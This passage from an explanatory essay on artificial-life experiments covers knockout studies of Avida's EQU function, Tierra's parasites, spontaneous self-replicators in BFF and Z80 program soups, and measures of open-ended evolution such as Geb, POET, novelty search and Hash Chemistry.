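Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested the role of harmful mutations more generally in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*. Populations that could not keep harmful mutations reached lower fitness than unrestricted ones. But EQU can apparently evolve without a step like the 110th. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012), one experiment sterilised every mutant that lost a function without gaining another. EQU still evolved in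 55 of 200 populations, compared with 67 of 200 without sterilisation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Reversing a mutation shows whether the finished function depends on it, but not how much the mutation changed the function's chance of evolving. To estimate that, researchers can restart evolution many times from different points in a population's history, as Blount and his colleagues did with frozen bacteria. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to do this with programs. In their example, which used genetic programming, a population's chance of eventually solving a problem sometimes rose without any rise in its fitness, so an experimenter tracking only fitness would have missed those steps.

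### Removing one instruction at a time

The team also tested which instructions the first EQU program in this lineage used. It replaced each of the program's 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing and checked which functions remained, a procedure similar to a gene knockout in biology. In 35 of the 60 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU.

EQU evolved gradually, even though removing any of the 35 instructions destroys it. Supporters of intelligent design argue that complex organs with this property, which they call irreducibly complex, could not have evolved this way. In this lineage, eight of the instructions came from the ancestor and mutations supplied the other 27, all but one of which were present before any program in the line could perform EQU. The knockouts also showed that 22 of the 35 were needed for simpler functions. Selection had therefore preserved many of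 the instructions before the last mutation made them work together in a new way.

The same pattern held in the other populations. In 19 of the 23, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. Yet those programs were 51 to 721 steps from the ancestor. Their parents could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, and typically seven.

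Knockouts can miss instructions that have a backup. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the team's shortest handwritten version. It turned out to be partly redundant, so it could lose some instructions one at a time but not together. Knockout counts are therefore minimum estimates of the instructions involved.

### Duplicated instructions

Gene duplication, which gave *E. coli* its new ability to use citrate, has a counterpart in Avida. A program sometimes divides unevenly after copying itself, and the offspring can then receive a stretch of instructions twice. One of the 23 mutations that completed EQU was a small duplication.

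The five-step calculation shows how a spare copy could be useful. Steps 2 and 3 perform the same operation on different inputs. If a program already had the instructions for step 2, duplicating them and then changing which input the copy reads would add step 3 and leave step 2 intact. This is only an illustration, and one duplication among 23 final mutations is little evidence about how much duplication matters overall.

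Programs tended to grow before EQU appeared, reaching 356 instructions in one case. Avida's designers had made this easier by giving each program running time in proportion to its length. A program with twice as many instructions takes about twice as long to copy, but it also gets twice the running time. Spiegelman's RNA, which shrank, had no such compensation for length.

### How far EQU is a change in kind

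EQU meets the test for a new function because the ancestor could do no logic, and a program that compares two numbers cannot be described as one that only copies itself faster or slower. EQU is not a new unit of selection, because each program still reproduced on its own. It also did not bring a new way of inheriting variation, since the programs used the same error-prone copying throughout.

Later work with Avida comes closer to passing the test about variation. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2025) examined populations whose mutation rates could evolve. Changing environments led to higher mutation rates and to genomes in which a larger share of mutations were beneficial. These genomes are a stronger candidate for something new in kind than the higher rates, which are only a change in quantity, but descendants still inherit them by ordinary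 copying with errors.

### Many ways to make a living

In Lenski's experiment, a function brought the same reward no matter how many programs performed it, and one type of program tended to take over. Walker linked each function to its own limited resource, so a function brought less reward when many programs performed it. EQU then evolved in 167 of 200 populations, compared with 67 of 200 when resources were unlimited.

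Greater diversity was one possible reason, because different kinds of program could coexist and explore different possibilities. But diversity was highest when resources were fairly scarce, while EQU evolved most often when the supply was about ten times larger. At the supply that gave the most diversity, a typical program performed only two functions, compared with six at the larger supply. A population could therefore contain many functions without any single program having enough of them to build EQU.

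Limited resources also reduced the harm of losing an old function. Once many programs performed NAND, performing it might multiply a program's speed by only about 1.19 instead of 2, while the first program to perform EQU still gained the full factor of 32. Of the 167 mutations that first produced EQU, 50 would have been neutral or harmful with unlimited resources. Walker then changed the rewards in the world with unlimited resources so that exchanging simpler functions for a harder one always gave a net benefit, and EQU evolved in 136 of 200 populations. More favorable exchanges therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the benefit of limited resources.

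At Google, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found a similar need for varied tasks in a different system. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* describes how they evolved 32-byte programs for an emulated Z80, a microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. Unlike Avida's ancestor, the first programs were random bytes, so the ability to copy themselves had to evolve too. The team divided about half a million programs among 32 areas and assigned each area a different polynomial for its programs to calculate. Programs usually interacted with neighbours, but 5% of the time they met a partner drawn from the whole population.

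When the areas were isolated from each other, the programs solved nothing harder than linear formulas. Occasional contact let them solve quadratic and cubic ones too, and the solutions often descended from programs that had solved easier tasks in other areas. Giving the entire population one task didn't help, even though 32 times as many programs then worked on it. Partial credit for answers close to the right number made no significant difference either. A program that solves a simpler formula may already have several of the parts needed to solve a harder one, while a program that gets nearly the right number may have none of them.

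The best intermediate tasks were also hard to guess. Populations of programs trained on tasks ordered from easy to hard did worse on quadratic and cubic formulas than populations trained on a sequence found in the evolved lineages.

### A circuit that used its own chip

In Avida, a program can use only the instructions and registers that Avida's designers provided. Physical hardware has other properties that evolution can also use. Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

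Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. He limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, where each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. An ordinary genetic algorithm varied the 1,800 bits that set the wiring, using mutation and crossover in a population of 50. A computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the difference between the average output voltages. Earlier attempts had failed with a stricter score that recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. Partial credit did help here, presumably because even a small difference in voltage was a step toward a solution.

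After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, a hardware version of a knockout, and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit worse. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally try to exclude. Thompson had specified the function in advance, as Lenski's team had with EQU, but he had not planned this way of performing it.

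Relying on such effects made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. It had evolved at about 31°C and worked across the ten-degree range it had been exposed to. When a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C, or an open window cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the delays in its components, which change with temperature.

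Delays also vary slightly between chips of the same type, and Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another one. In this experiment he tested only moving it to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% there, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures, so that a circuit would have to work on all of them to score well.

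## Can self-copying programs arise and evolve when no goal is set?

Lenski's team decided in advance to reward programs for comparing two numbers, and Thompson decided that his circuit should tell two tones apart. An experimenter can also set no such goal. Programs then persist only by getting copied, and whatever helps a program get copied is an improvement, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. Researchers have run such experiments since the first years of electronic computing. In some, they also leave out a handwritten ancestor like Avida's, to find out whether self-copying programs can arise where there were none.

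### Numbers that multiply only in company

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli began the first known experiments of this kind in 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The computer there had about 5 kilobytes of memory, so he used a row of at most 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. He took his starting numbers from shuffled playing cards, according to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*.

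In each generation, a number *n* leaves a copy of itself *n* cells to the right, or to the left if *n* is negative. A lone 5 therefore moves five cells each generation and never multiplies. It leaves a second copy only if it lands on a cell that held another number. If that number was −3, the second copy goes three cells to the left of where the 5 started. When two different numbers land on the same cell, a rule that Barricelli called a norm decides the result. Under the simplest norm, both numbers vanish. Under others, they produce a new number, which serves as a mutation.

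Under these rules, some groups of numbers multiply although none of their members could do so alone. The table follows one of Barricelli's own examples, with dots for empty cells. It does not show that the group also drifts three cells to the left in each generation.

| Generation | Contents of the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 |
| 1 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 −3 1 −3 |
| 2 | 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 −3 1 −3 · −3 1 · 5 · · −3 |

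After two generations there are two complete groups and the beginnings of a third. Barricelli called such a group a symbioorganism. He concluded that copying and mutation were not enough to start evolution, and that separate elements first had to come to depend on each other.

Barricelli also reported parasites that could multiply only beside a host, exchanges of parts that resembled crossover, and patterns that repaired themselves after damage. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt his system and saw sparse random numbers organise into dense, repeating patterns. They also built a two-dimensional version, which Barricelli had only speculated about. But they note that he lacked the resources to verify his stronger claims rigorously, and they have so far only proposed a test of self-repair. The evidence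 for parasites and self-repair is therefore still mostly Barricelli's own reports, although the multiplying patterns are easy to confirm.

Barricelli's larger runs lasted up to 5,000 generations and tended to end in what he called "organized homogeneity", with one simple symbioorganism repeated throughout the world. He said he could prevent this by using different norms in different parts of the row, or by exchanging segments between separate runs. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that his symbioorganisms "are not living" in the usual sense of the word. According to *News archive* (2022), his last paper on the subject, published in 1987, suggested ways to evolve symbioorganisms that could develop "a language and technology of their own".

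### Tierra's parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray deliberately set aside the question of how self-copying programs arise. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) compares his aim to the sudden diversification of animals about 600 million years ago, long after life began. He wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let it multiply in Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 copies had filled the memory, a routine called the reaper began removing programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest and those that had caused the most errors.

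Ray thought that random changes to ordinary machine code would almost always ruin it, so he designed a language whose programs would more often still work after such changes. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another part of its code, a program specifies a pattern made from two do-nothing instructions, which can be written as 0 and 1, and the processor looks for the nearest complementary pattern. These patterns take up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions. The remaining instructions find the program's beginning and end, subtract to get its length, reserve that much memory, and run a copying routine.

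The pattern 1100 marks the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. A single-bit mutation can turn 1100 into 1110. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine.

Such an offspring can't reproduce by itself. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so other programs can read and run the code in it. When the offspring calls for a copying routine and a neighbour within a few hundred instructions has one, the processor runs the neighbour's routine, which copies the offspring's 45 instructions. Ray called these programs parasites. They don't harm their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

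Hosts evolved in response, and some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it persisted indefinitely with the original ancestor as host. In runs dominated by resistant hosts, a 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could use them. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control of the parasite's processor, which made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

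Program size also changed without parasites. The University of Delaware magazine Messenger reported that the smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Like Spiegelman's RNA, it had lost parts it did not need.

Ray designed neither the parasites nor the resistance to them. Both count as new functions, because programs in the ancestor's population did not interact. The code was less novel, since the parasite was just the first 45 instructions of the ancestor with one bit changed, and it worked because Ray had allowed programs to run each other's code. He had also written the self-copying code himself. No new unit of selection appeared. Some hyper-parasites could reproduce only in clusters, which hints at one, but each still produced copies of itself and no cluster reproduced as a whole.

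### Starting from random bytes

Some researchers tried to produce self-copying programs without writing the first one by hand. In Coreworld, which Steen Rasmussen and colleagues described in 1990, many programs ran at once in a shared memory, and each instruction they ran used up some of a local supply of energy. Pairs of instructions that copied themselves often took over. When the team added a more complex self-replicator, errors in its own copying drove it extinct. In 1996 Andrew Pargellis reported a system in which self-replicators appeared either by chance in the random starting material or by mutation from imperfect replicators.

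Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, recount these attempts and report the best-known experiment of the kind. The team, mostly at Google, filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer did the following:

1. It paired the programs at random.
2. It joined each pair into a single string of 128 bytes.
3. It ran the string from the first byte, up to a fixed limit.
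4. It cut the result in half and returned the halves to the soup.

The language, called BFF, has ten instructions. They move two pointers along the string, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. All other byte values do nothing. Program and data occupy the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The experiment does not score, add or remove programs. A self-replicator can spread only by copying itself over its partner.

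Recognising a self-replicator among 131,072 programs is difficult, so the team measured the whole soup. Its measure, "high-order entropy", is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes minus the length of the shortest description of the soup, both in bits per byte. Shannon entropy is high when many byte values are about equally common. Nobody can calculate the shortest description in general, so the team used the soup's compressed size.

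Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and don't compress, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If every cell in the soup held the same byte, both terms would be close to 0, and so would the measure. If the soup consisted of copies of one program whose 64 bytes all differ, the entropy would be 6 bits and the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the measure would be near 6. A sudden rise therefore signals that something has filled the soup with copies.

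Self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The team had set a low rate of random mutation in these runs, but the programs' effects on each other were enough to produce takeovers. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and when the team also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, they occurred in about half the runs.

To check whether the self-replicators were there from the start, the team stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds. Self-replicators had taken over in only three. Even when the team placed a handwritten self-replicator in a random soup, it took over within that time in only 22% of runs. It can fail because it has an even chance of being the second program in its first pair, and the first program may then overwrite it. So some early self-replicators probably appeared and were lost, but too few to explain the later takeovers.

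The team traced the origin of each byte in one run. The first self-replicator arose at about round 2,355 from pieces copied between programs. It could not handle zeros, which end loops, and another family took over after a period of "zero-poisoning". The team concluded from such evidence that self-replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

### Finding one without the soup

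A takeover shows that a self-replicator exists, but the first one may have appeared long before. Knierim and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Computational Life*, therefore built a detector that tests for self-replication directly. It runs a program next to random bytes, takes what the program wrote there, runs that next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this chain several times with different random bytes. A program counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are consistently preserved.

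With this detector, the team could compare the soup with searches in which programs never meet.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested to find a self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as in a soup near takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

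The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program's length apart, so that a simple loop copies each byte to the matching place in the partner. Choosing that value required someone to understand the language, so the last two rows are not blind searches. The blind search in the second row took only about six times as many programs as the soup.

One possible objection is that drawing a new program changes every byte, while an interaction in the soup changes only about 1–2%. The team therefore also tried gradual mutation. When each step changed 1% of bytes and all values were equally likely, mutation took 440 million programs to find a self-replicator. With byte frequencies taken from the soup it took 19 million, about four times the soup's figure, and with the best hand-tuned frequencies it took just under a million. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is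 "not an unusually powerful search operator", and the tuned searches support this. But the soup did much better than mutation when the amount of change was the same and the search used no human knowledge of the language.

Discovery was also much quicker than takeover. Testing five million programs corresponds to 2.5 million interactions, which a soup of 131,072 programs would complete in about 38 rounds. The 2024 runs that succeeded usually needed thousands of rounds. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of BFF, but it suggests that much of the wait was for a self-replicator that could survive and spread. A self-replicator can spread only through interaction, because it needs another program to write its copy onto.

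The team also tested whether self-replicators form gradually from parts that have already been copied and joined. It traced how each copied string was built from earlier ones, and cancelled any interaction that joined parts beyond a set number of levels. Self-replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. When the team forbade copying entirely, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of very long runs still produced a self-replicator. The traced run suggests that self-replicators may be assembled from copied parts, but they can also arise without such assembly.

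### Languages in which none appeared

A one-in-29-million chance is roughly the chance of getting three particular bytes right at random. Self-replicators are common in BFF because very short ones work, and Knierim and colleagues mention a copying program of only four bytes. In the 2024 team's adapted version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program. Longer self-replicators built on it, and self-replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds.

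The same team found no self-replicators in SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything that any computer can, but the shortest self-replicator the team could write in it had 60 bytes. The team then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. If all 25 had to be exactly right, a random string would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of matching. Neither language produced a self-replicator in billions of executions, although a handwritten one often took over quickly.

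A system can support a general-purpose computer without being able to support a machine that copies itself, although von Neumann's design had suggested otherwise. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* with a row of cells on which computing heads move. Each head marks the cells it visits, and any other head that reaches a marked cell stops permanently. A single head can carry out any computation, but no information can pass from one head to another, so no active pattern can keep multiplying.

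The choice of language therefore matters a great deal, and so far people have made that choice. Within a suitable language, though, self-replicators arise without anyone designing them. They meet the test for a new unit of selection, because something that left no copies of itself begins to leave them. This undermines the sceptic's assumption that new kinds can come only from a designer or from mutation and recombination under selection. Selection among copies cannot begin until something makes copies, so the first self-replicator must arise another way, and in these experiments a fairly short search was enough. Because the search was so short, its success is poor evidence that long accumulation could produce anything complicated.

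### A better way to copy

Evolution by selection can start once programs copy themselves, and in one case it then changed how they copy. Cicala and colleagues' Z80 programs also began as random bytes. The researchers usually rewarded programs for solving formulas, but they also ran controls without any tasks. The first self-replicators to spread were chains of paired instructions, with each pair copying two bytes to the partner program. The chain took up all 32 bytes of the program.

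A second type later replaced the first, even without tasks, though more slowly. It used a Z80 instruction called LDIR, which copies a whole block of memory at once. These programs needed only a few bytes to set up the copy, and they kept working after mutations more often than the chains did, so they had an advantage without any experimenter rewarding them. The remaining bytes could hold anything and still pass to the offspring, much like the extra device in von Neumann's machine. This is arguably a new way of inheriting variation, because the programs could now pass on material unrelated to copying.

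The Z80's designers, however, had already built block copying into a single instruction, LDIR. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and its close relatives, programs had to evolve a loop that copied one byte at a time. Such loops consistently took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

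## Why does artificial evolution level off?

In worlds of self-copying programs, new forms tend to appear quickly at first, and most later ones are variations on them. Tierra produced parasites and resistant hosts, but never anything that differed from its first programs as much as an animal differs from a bacterium. In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria describe a general consensus that artificial systems lack some element of the consistent innovation seen in nature. Researchers disagree about what that element is. The answer matters to the sceptic's argument, because a system that always levels off might need a designer to get it going again.

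Levelling off is also hard to measure. Mutation keeps producing new programs, so a simple count of them would make almost any system look inventive. A useful measure has to count only the new things that matter.

### Counting what lasts

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long the components of an evolving system last, on the assumption that useful innovations persist. The researcher chooses a kind of component to follow, such as a gene or a whole genotype, and gives each one a counter that rises by one for every time step in which it exists. Diversity is the number of components present, and mean activity is the average of their counters. New activity is the sum of the counters that have recently become high enough to suggest that a component is useful, divided by the diversity.

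Suppose a population contains three genotypes that have lasted 400, 50 and 3 steps. The diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 151. If a genotype counts as newly proven when it has lasted between 40 and 60 steps, the new activity is 50 divided by 3, or about 17.

Some useless components also last a long time by luck. To allow for this, the researcher runs a "shadow" population alongside the real one. Whenever an individual is born or dies in the real population, one is born or dies in the shadow, but which one is random. The researcher then attributes to selection only the activity above the shadow's level.

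Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used these figures to sort evolving systems into three classes: those with no adaptive activity, those whose adaptive activity stays within bounds, and those whose adaptive activity keeps growing. They tested Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and it never reached the third class at any mutation rate they tried. They placed the fossil record, measured by the families of organisms alive at each date, in the third class because the number of families kept rising.

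The comparison with the fossil record is imperfect. Recent rocks are easier to study than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in the number of families, and the fossil record has no shadow population. The definition of unbounded growth is also strict. It requires a quantity to keep growing at least in proportion to time, so diversity that rose forever as the square root of time would count as bounded.

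### Geb, the world that passed

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial world to reach the top class. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon describes a grid of 20 by 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genome, and the network's outputs make the agent turn, move, mate or kill the agent in front of it. No fitness function scores the agents. The first agents have a genome of a single bit, and crossover can lengthen a genome by one bit at a time.

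In every run, the agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to fight and mate, and each agent's signals kept its neighbours moving. "Rebels" later evolved that could turn to face these agents and attack them. Channon could not explain later developments in detail, so he turned to statistics, tracking parts of the growth rules that the agents actually used. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed well above the shadow's.

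After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test itself. The shadow population drifts away from the real one, so it eventually stops being a fair comparison. A single component that never disappears can also keep raising the mean forever. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps, and used the median as well as the mean. Geb still passed in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population either nearly died out or stopped reproducing, which Channon attributed to its small size.

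*The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, identifies a gap in the revised test too. If 51 of 100 components never change, their counters rise at every step and so does the median, even if the other 49 only replace one another. The team also thinks it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class but that no one would call open-ended.

Dolson and colleagues' toolbox sets no pass mark. It compares systems by how much the population changes, how many new things appear, how complex the most complex member is, and how diverse the population is. To filter out noise, it counts only lineages that survive for some time. López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of these measures make sense only in Avida, although Dolson and colleagues also tested them on a quite different system. The toolbox has no measure for a new unit of selection, but its designers say they would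 welcome one.

Geb's result is good evidence that its genomes kept acquiring parts that selection preserved. It is much weaker evidence of new kinds of behaviour, because Channon accepts that identifying new behaviours in Geb is impossible in practice, and each network could have at most 20 neurons.

### Brooks and the missing ingredient

In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed possible reasons for such disappointments. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their artificial environments might be too simple, their computers might be too weak, or their models of life might be missing something that nobody had yet thought of. He took the last possibility seriously and compared it to simulating falling objects but leaving out their mass. The objects fall correctly, and the mistake shows only when they collide. He was not suggesting that the missing element was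 a soul or a vital force.

Brooks's idea is hard to test until somebody names the ingredient, and several people have proposed candidates. Clegg (2008), in *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, suggests development, the process by which a genome builds a body. He notes that nobody had evolved the design of a car or a house, because the search grows exponentially when many parts affect one another. Living things reuse genes in different places and times, so one mutation can alter many parts in a coordinated way. Dolson (2019), in *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems*, points instead to ecology, because interactions between organisms create feedback that promotes further diversity. Geb had simple forms of both development and ecology, which may be why it did better than most.

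### A bigger world or better parts

If small worlds cause the levelling off, larger ones should delay or prevent it. Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tested this by enlarging the world and raising the limit on neurons. The complexity of the most complex agent levelled off when he raised only one of the two, but kept increasing for as far as he could test when he raised both. The increase was only logarithmic, so each doubling of the world and the networks added about the same small amount. Size does limit complexity in Geb, but a large gain would require a far larger world and far larger networks.

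A fixed set of parts or tasks can also stop evolution, no matter how large the world is. In Lenski's Avida experiment, once a program performed all nine rewarded functions, it could gain little except by copying itself faster.

A clearer test came from POET, a system that Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley presented in 2019. It evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers that learn to cross them. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it often moves a walker from one course to another. Some of the walkers crossed courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not.

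The first version described each course by a few numbers, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps, and eventually stopped producing courses that were both new and solvable. In 2020 the team let small neural networks draw the terrain instead, which allowed far more shapes. The number of new courses solved then kept rising until the end of the run. This is good evidence that the fixed description had caused the levelling off in that system. But the team had to notice the limit and remove it, so the case also fits the sceptical view that people must supply each new kind of possibility.

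### When only fast copying pays

Programs that persist only by getting copied often do best by becoming short, as they did in Tierra and as RNA did in Spiegelman's experiments. A fitness function can prevent this, but Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, argue that "artificial selection can only select for that which is specified", so anything else must come from interactions within the system.

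In a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman, agents lived in a world with two patches of food whose summers fell at different times. A patch yielded less after the agents had eaten too much or too little of it. Two ways of life evolved, although nobody had specified either. Farmers stayed on one patch, while nomads travelled between the two, arriving at each in its summer. Farmers could live without nomads, but nomads died out without farmers to tend the patches in their absence.

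Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley tried to state in general what such a world needs. In 2014 they proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must meet some minimum requirement, which is not trivial, before they can reproduce.
- New kinds of individual must create new ways of meeting it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the system should limit how large and complex they can become.

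Under the first condition, an individual that meets the requirement gains nothing from being faster or simpler than the others.

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test these ideas. Its inhabitants are coloured circles controlled by neural networks, and each must find a place that matches its own colours before it can reproduce. It then settles there, which changes the colours that later arrivals encounter and so creates places for new kinds of circle. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros removed the first three conditions in separate experiments and found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three to keep producing change and novelty. The result comes from one world, built by the people who proposed the conditions. It also shows only that the conditions are necessary there, so a system could meet all of them and still level off.

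### Rewarding whatever is new

Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble it, so a program that rewards resemblance to the goal will discard the steps needed to reach it. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to the goal.

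Their best-known test used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they scored robots by their final distance from the exit, robots collected in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs reached the exit. When they used novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing far from where earlier ones had finished, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. Both versions used NEAT to evolve the robots' neural networks. But when they opened the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander off, novelty search rarely found the exit, because there were endless new places to finish and almost all of them were useless.

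*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to whole worlds. In each world, several neural networks compete for the cells of a grid and adjust themselves by gradient descent to gain territory. Many such worlds freeze, turn into noise or are taken over by a single network. The team ran 30 worlds at once and regularly replaced the least novel with altered copies of the most novel. The team reports moving waves, shapes that held together as they moved, and clusters that sent out cells to colonise distant areas.

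The method appears to keep worlds from freezing. However, a world's score depends on a list of past behaviours, and the program deletes the oldest entries when the list is full, so a deleted behaviour can count as new again. The researchers also chose the statistics and the image-recognition model used to measure difference, so selection can favour only the differences that these detect.

### Groups that count as individuals

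Some of the largest changes in nature came when groups began to reproduce as wholes. Most artificial worlds fix the unit that reproduces, which may prevent any new level of organisation from forming. Bedau and colleagues concede that their measures may also miss a new level, because the researcher has to choose the components in advance. They still expect a new level to leave traces at the old one. For instance, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life began. They saw no such trace in Echo.

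Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry lets single particles and groups of any size compete. It scores them with a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. Higher scorers tend to replace lower ones. Sayama uses the term "cardinality leap" for the huge increase in possibilities that comes from allowing groups of any size. The table assumes 1,000 types of particle and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

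| Particles in the group | Possible groups | Typical gap between the best score and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 3 | 167 million | 1 in 167 million |
| 4 | 42 billion | 1 in 42 billion |

The best pair will almost certainly beat the best single particle, and the best group of three will beat the best pair. A larger group can therefore nearly always do better, even though the rules don't reward size directly.

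*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews this family of models and extends the latest one. In that model, a clump of touching cells on a square grid counts as an individual. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the scores of their clumps, and copies the winner over the loser, with occasional deaths and mutations.

On grids up to 300 cells wide, the clumps stayed at two or three cells even after 20,000 steps, ten times as long as the team's other experiments. New patterns appeared throughout. On many larger grids, the clumps kept growing until they averaged thousands of cells and one giant clump did most of the copying. This happened in five of ten runs on grids 320 cells wide.

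The giants won because the program picks cells, and so picks large clumps more often, not because they had better scores. With 10,000 occupied cells, a clump of three has about a 0.06% chance of taking part in a given contest, while a clump of 1,000 has a 19% chance. Small grids had prevented this feedback only because their edges cut off growing clumps. When the team joined opposite edges, removing the border, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, on both small and large grids. They filled about 65% of the grid regardless of its size.

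So a larger world can push a system into a very different state, as Turing suggested with his atomic pile. But Horiguchi and Sayama call size a deliberately simple summary, not a rigorous measure of complexity. By Miconi's standard, a giant clump resembles rubble, since its parts do not work together to do anything. The steady supply of new patterns on small grids is also less impressive than it sounds, because with 1,000 cell types even three cells in a row can form a billion patterns, too many for any run to exhaust. And no new unit of selection evolved, because clumps counted as individuals under the rules from the start.

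Other experiments in the same paper support the case for ecology. When clumps competed only with others nearby, larger ones tended to evolve. When some contests worked like rock-paper-scissors, more kinds of pattern appeared, because no single kind could beat all the others. When every contest worked that way, the clumps stayed small.

### The price of repeating evolution

Perhaps the experiments have been too short. Dolson and colleagues note that the fitness of Lenski's bacteria has followed a power law for more than 60,000 generations, so it rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. A short stretch of such a curve looks much like levelling off.

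In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution from the first animals with nerve cells to humans. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each nervous system performed about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a small worm's. Over roughly a billion years, or on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. The largest published estimate for training a single AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 200 trillion times smaller. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, they would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 24 years.

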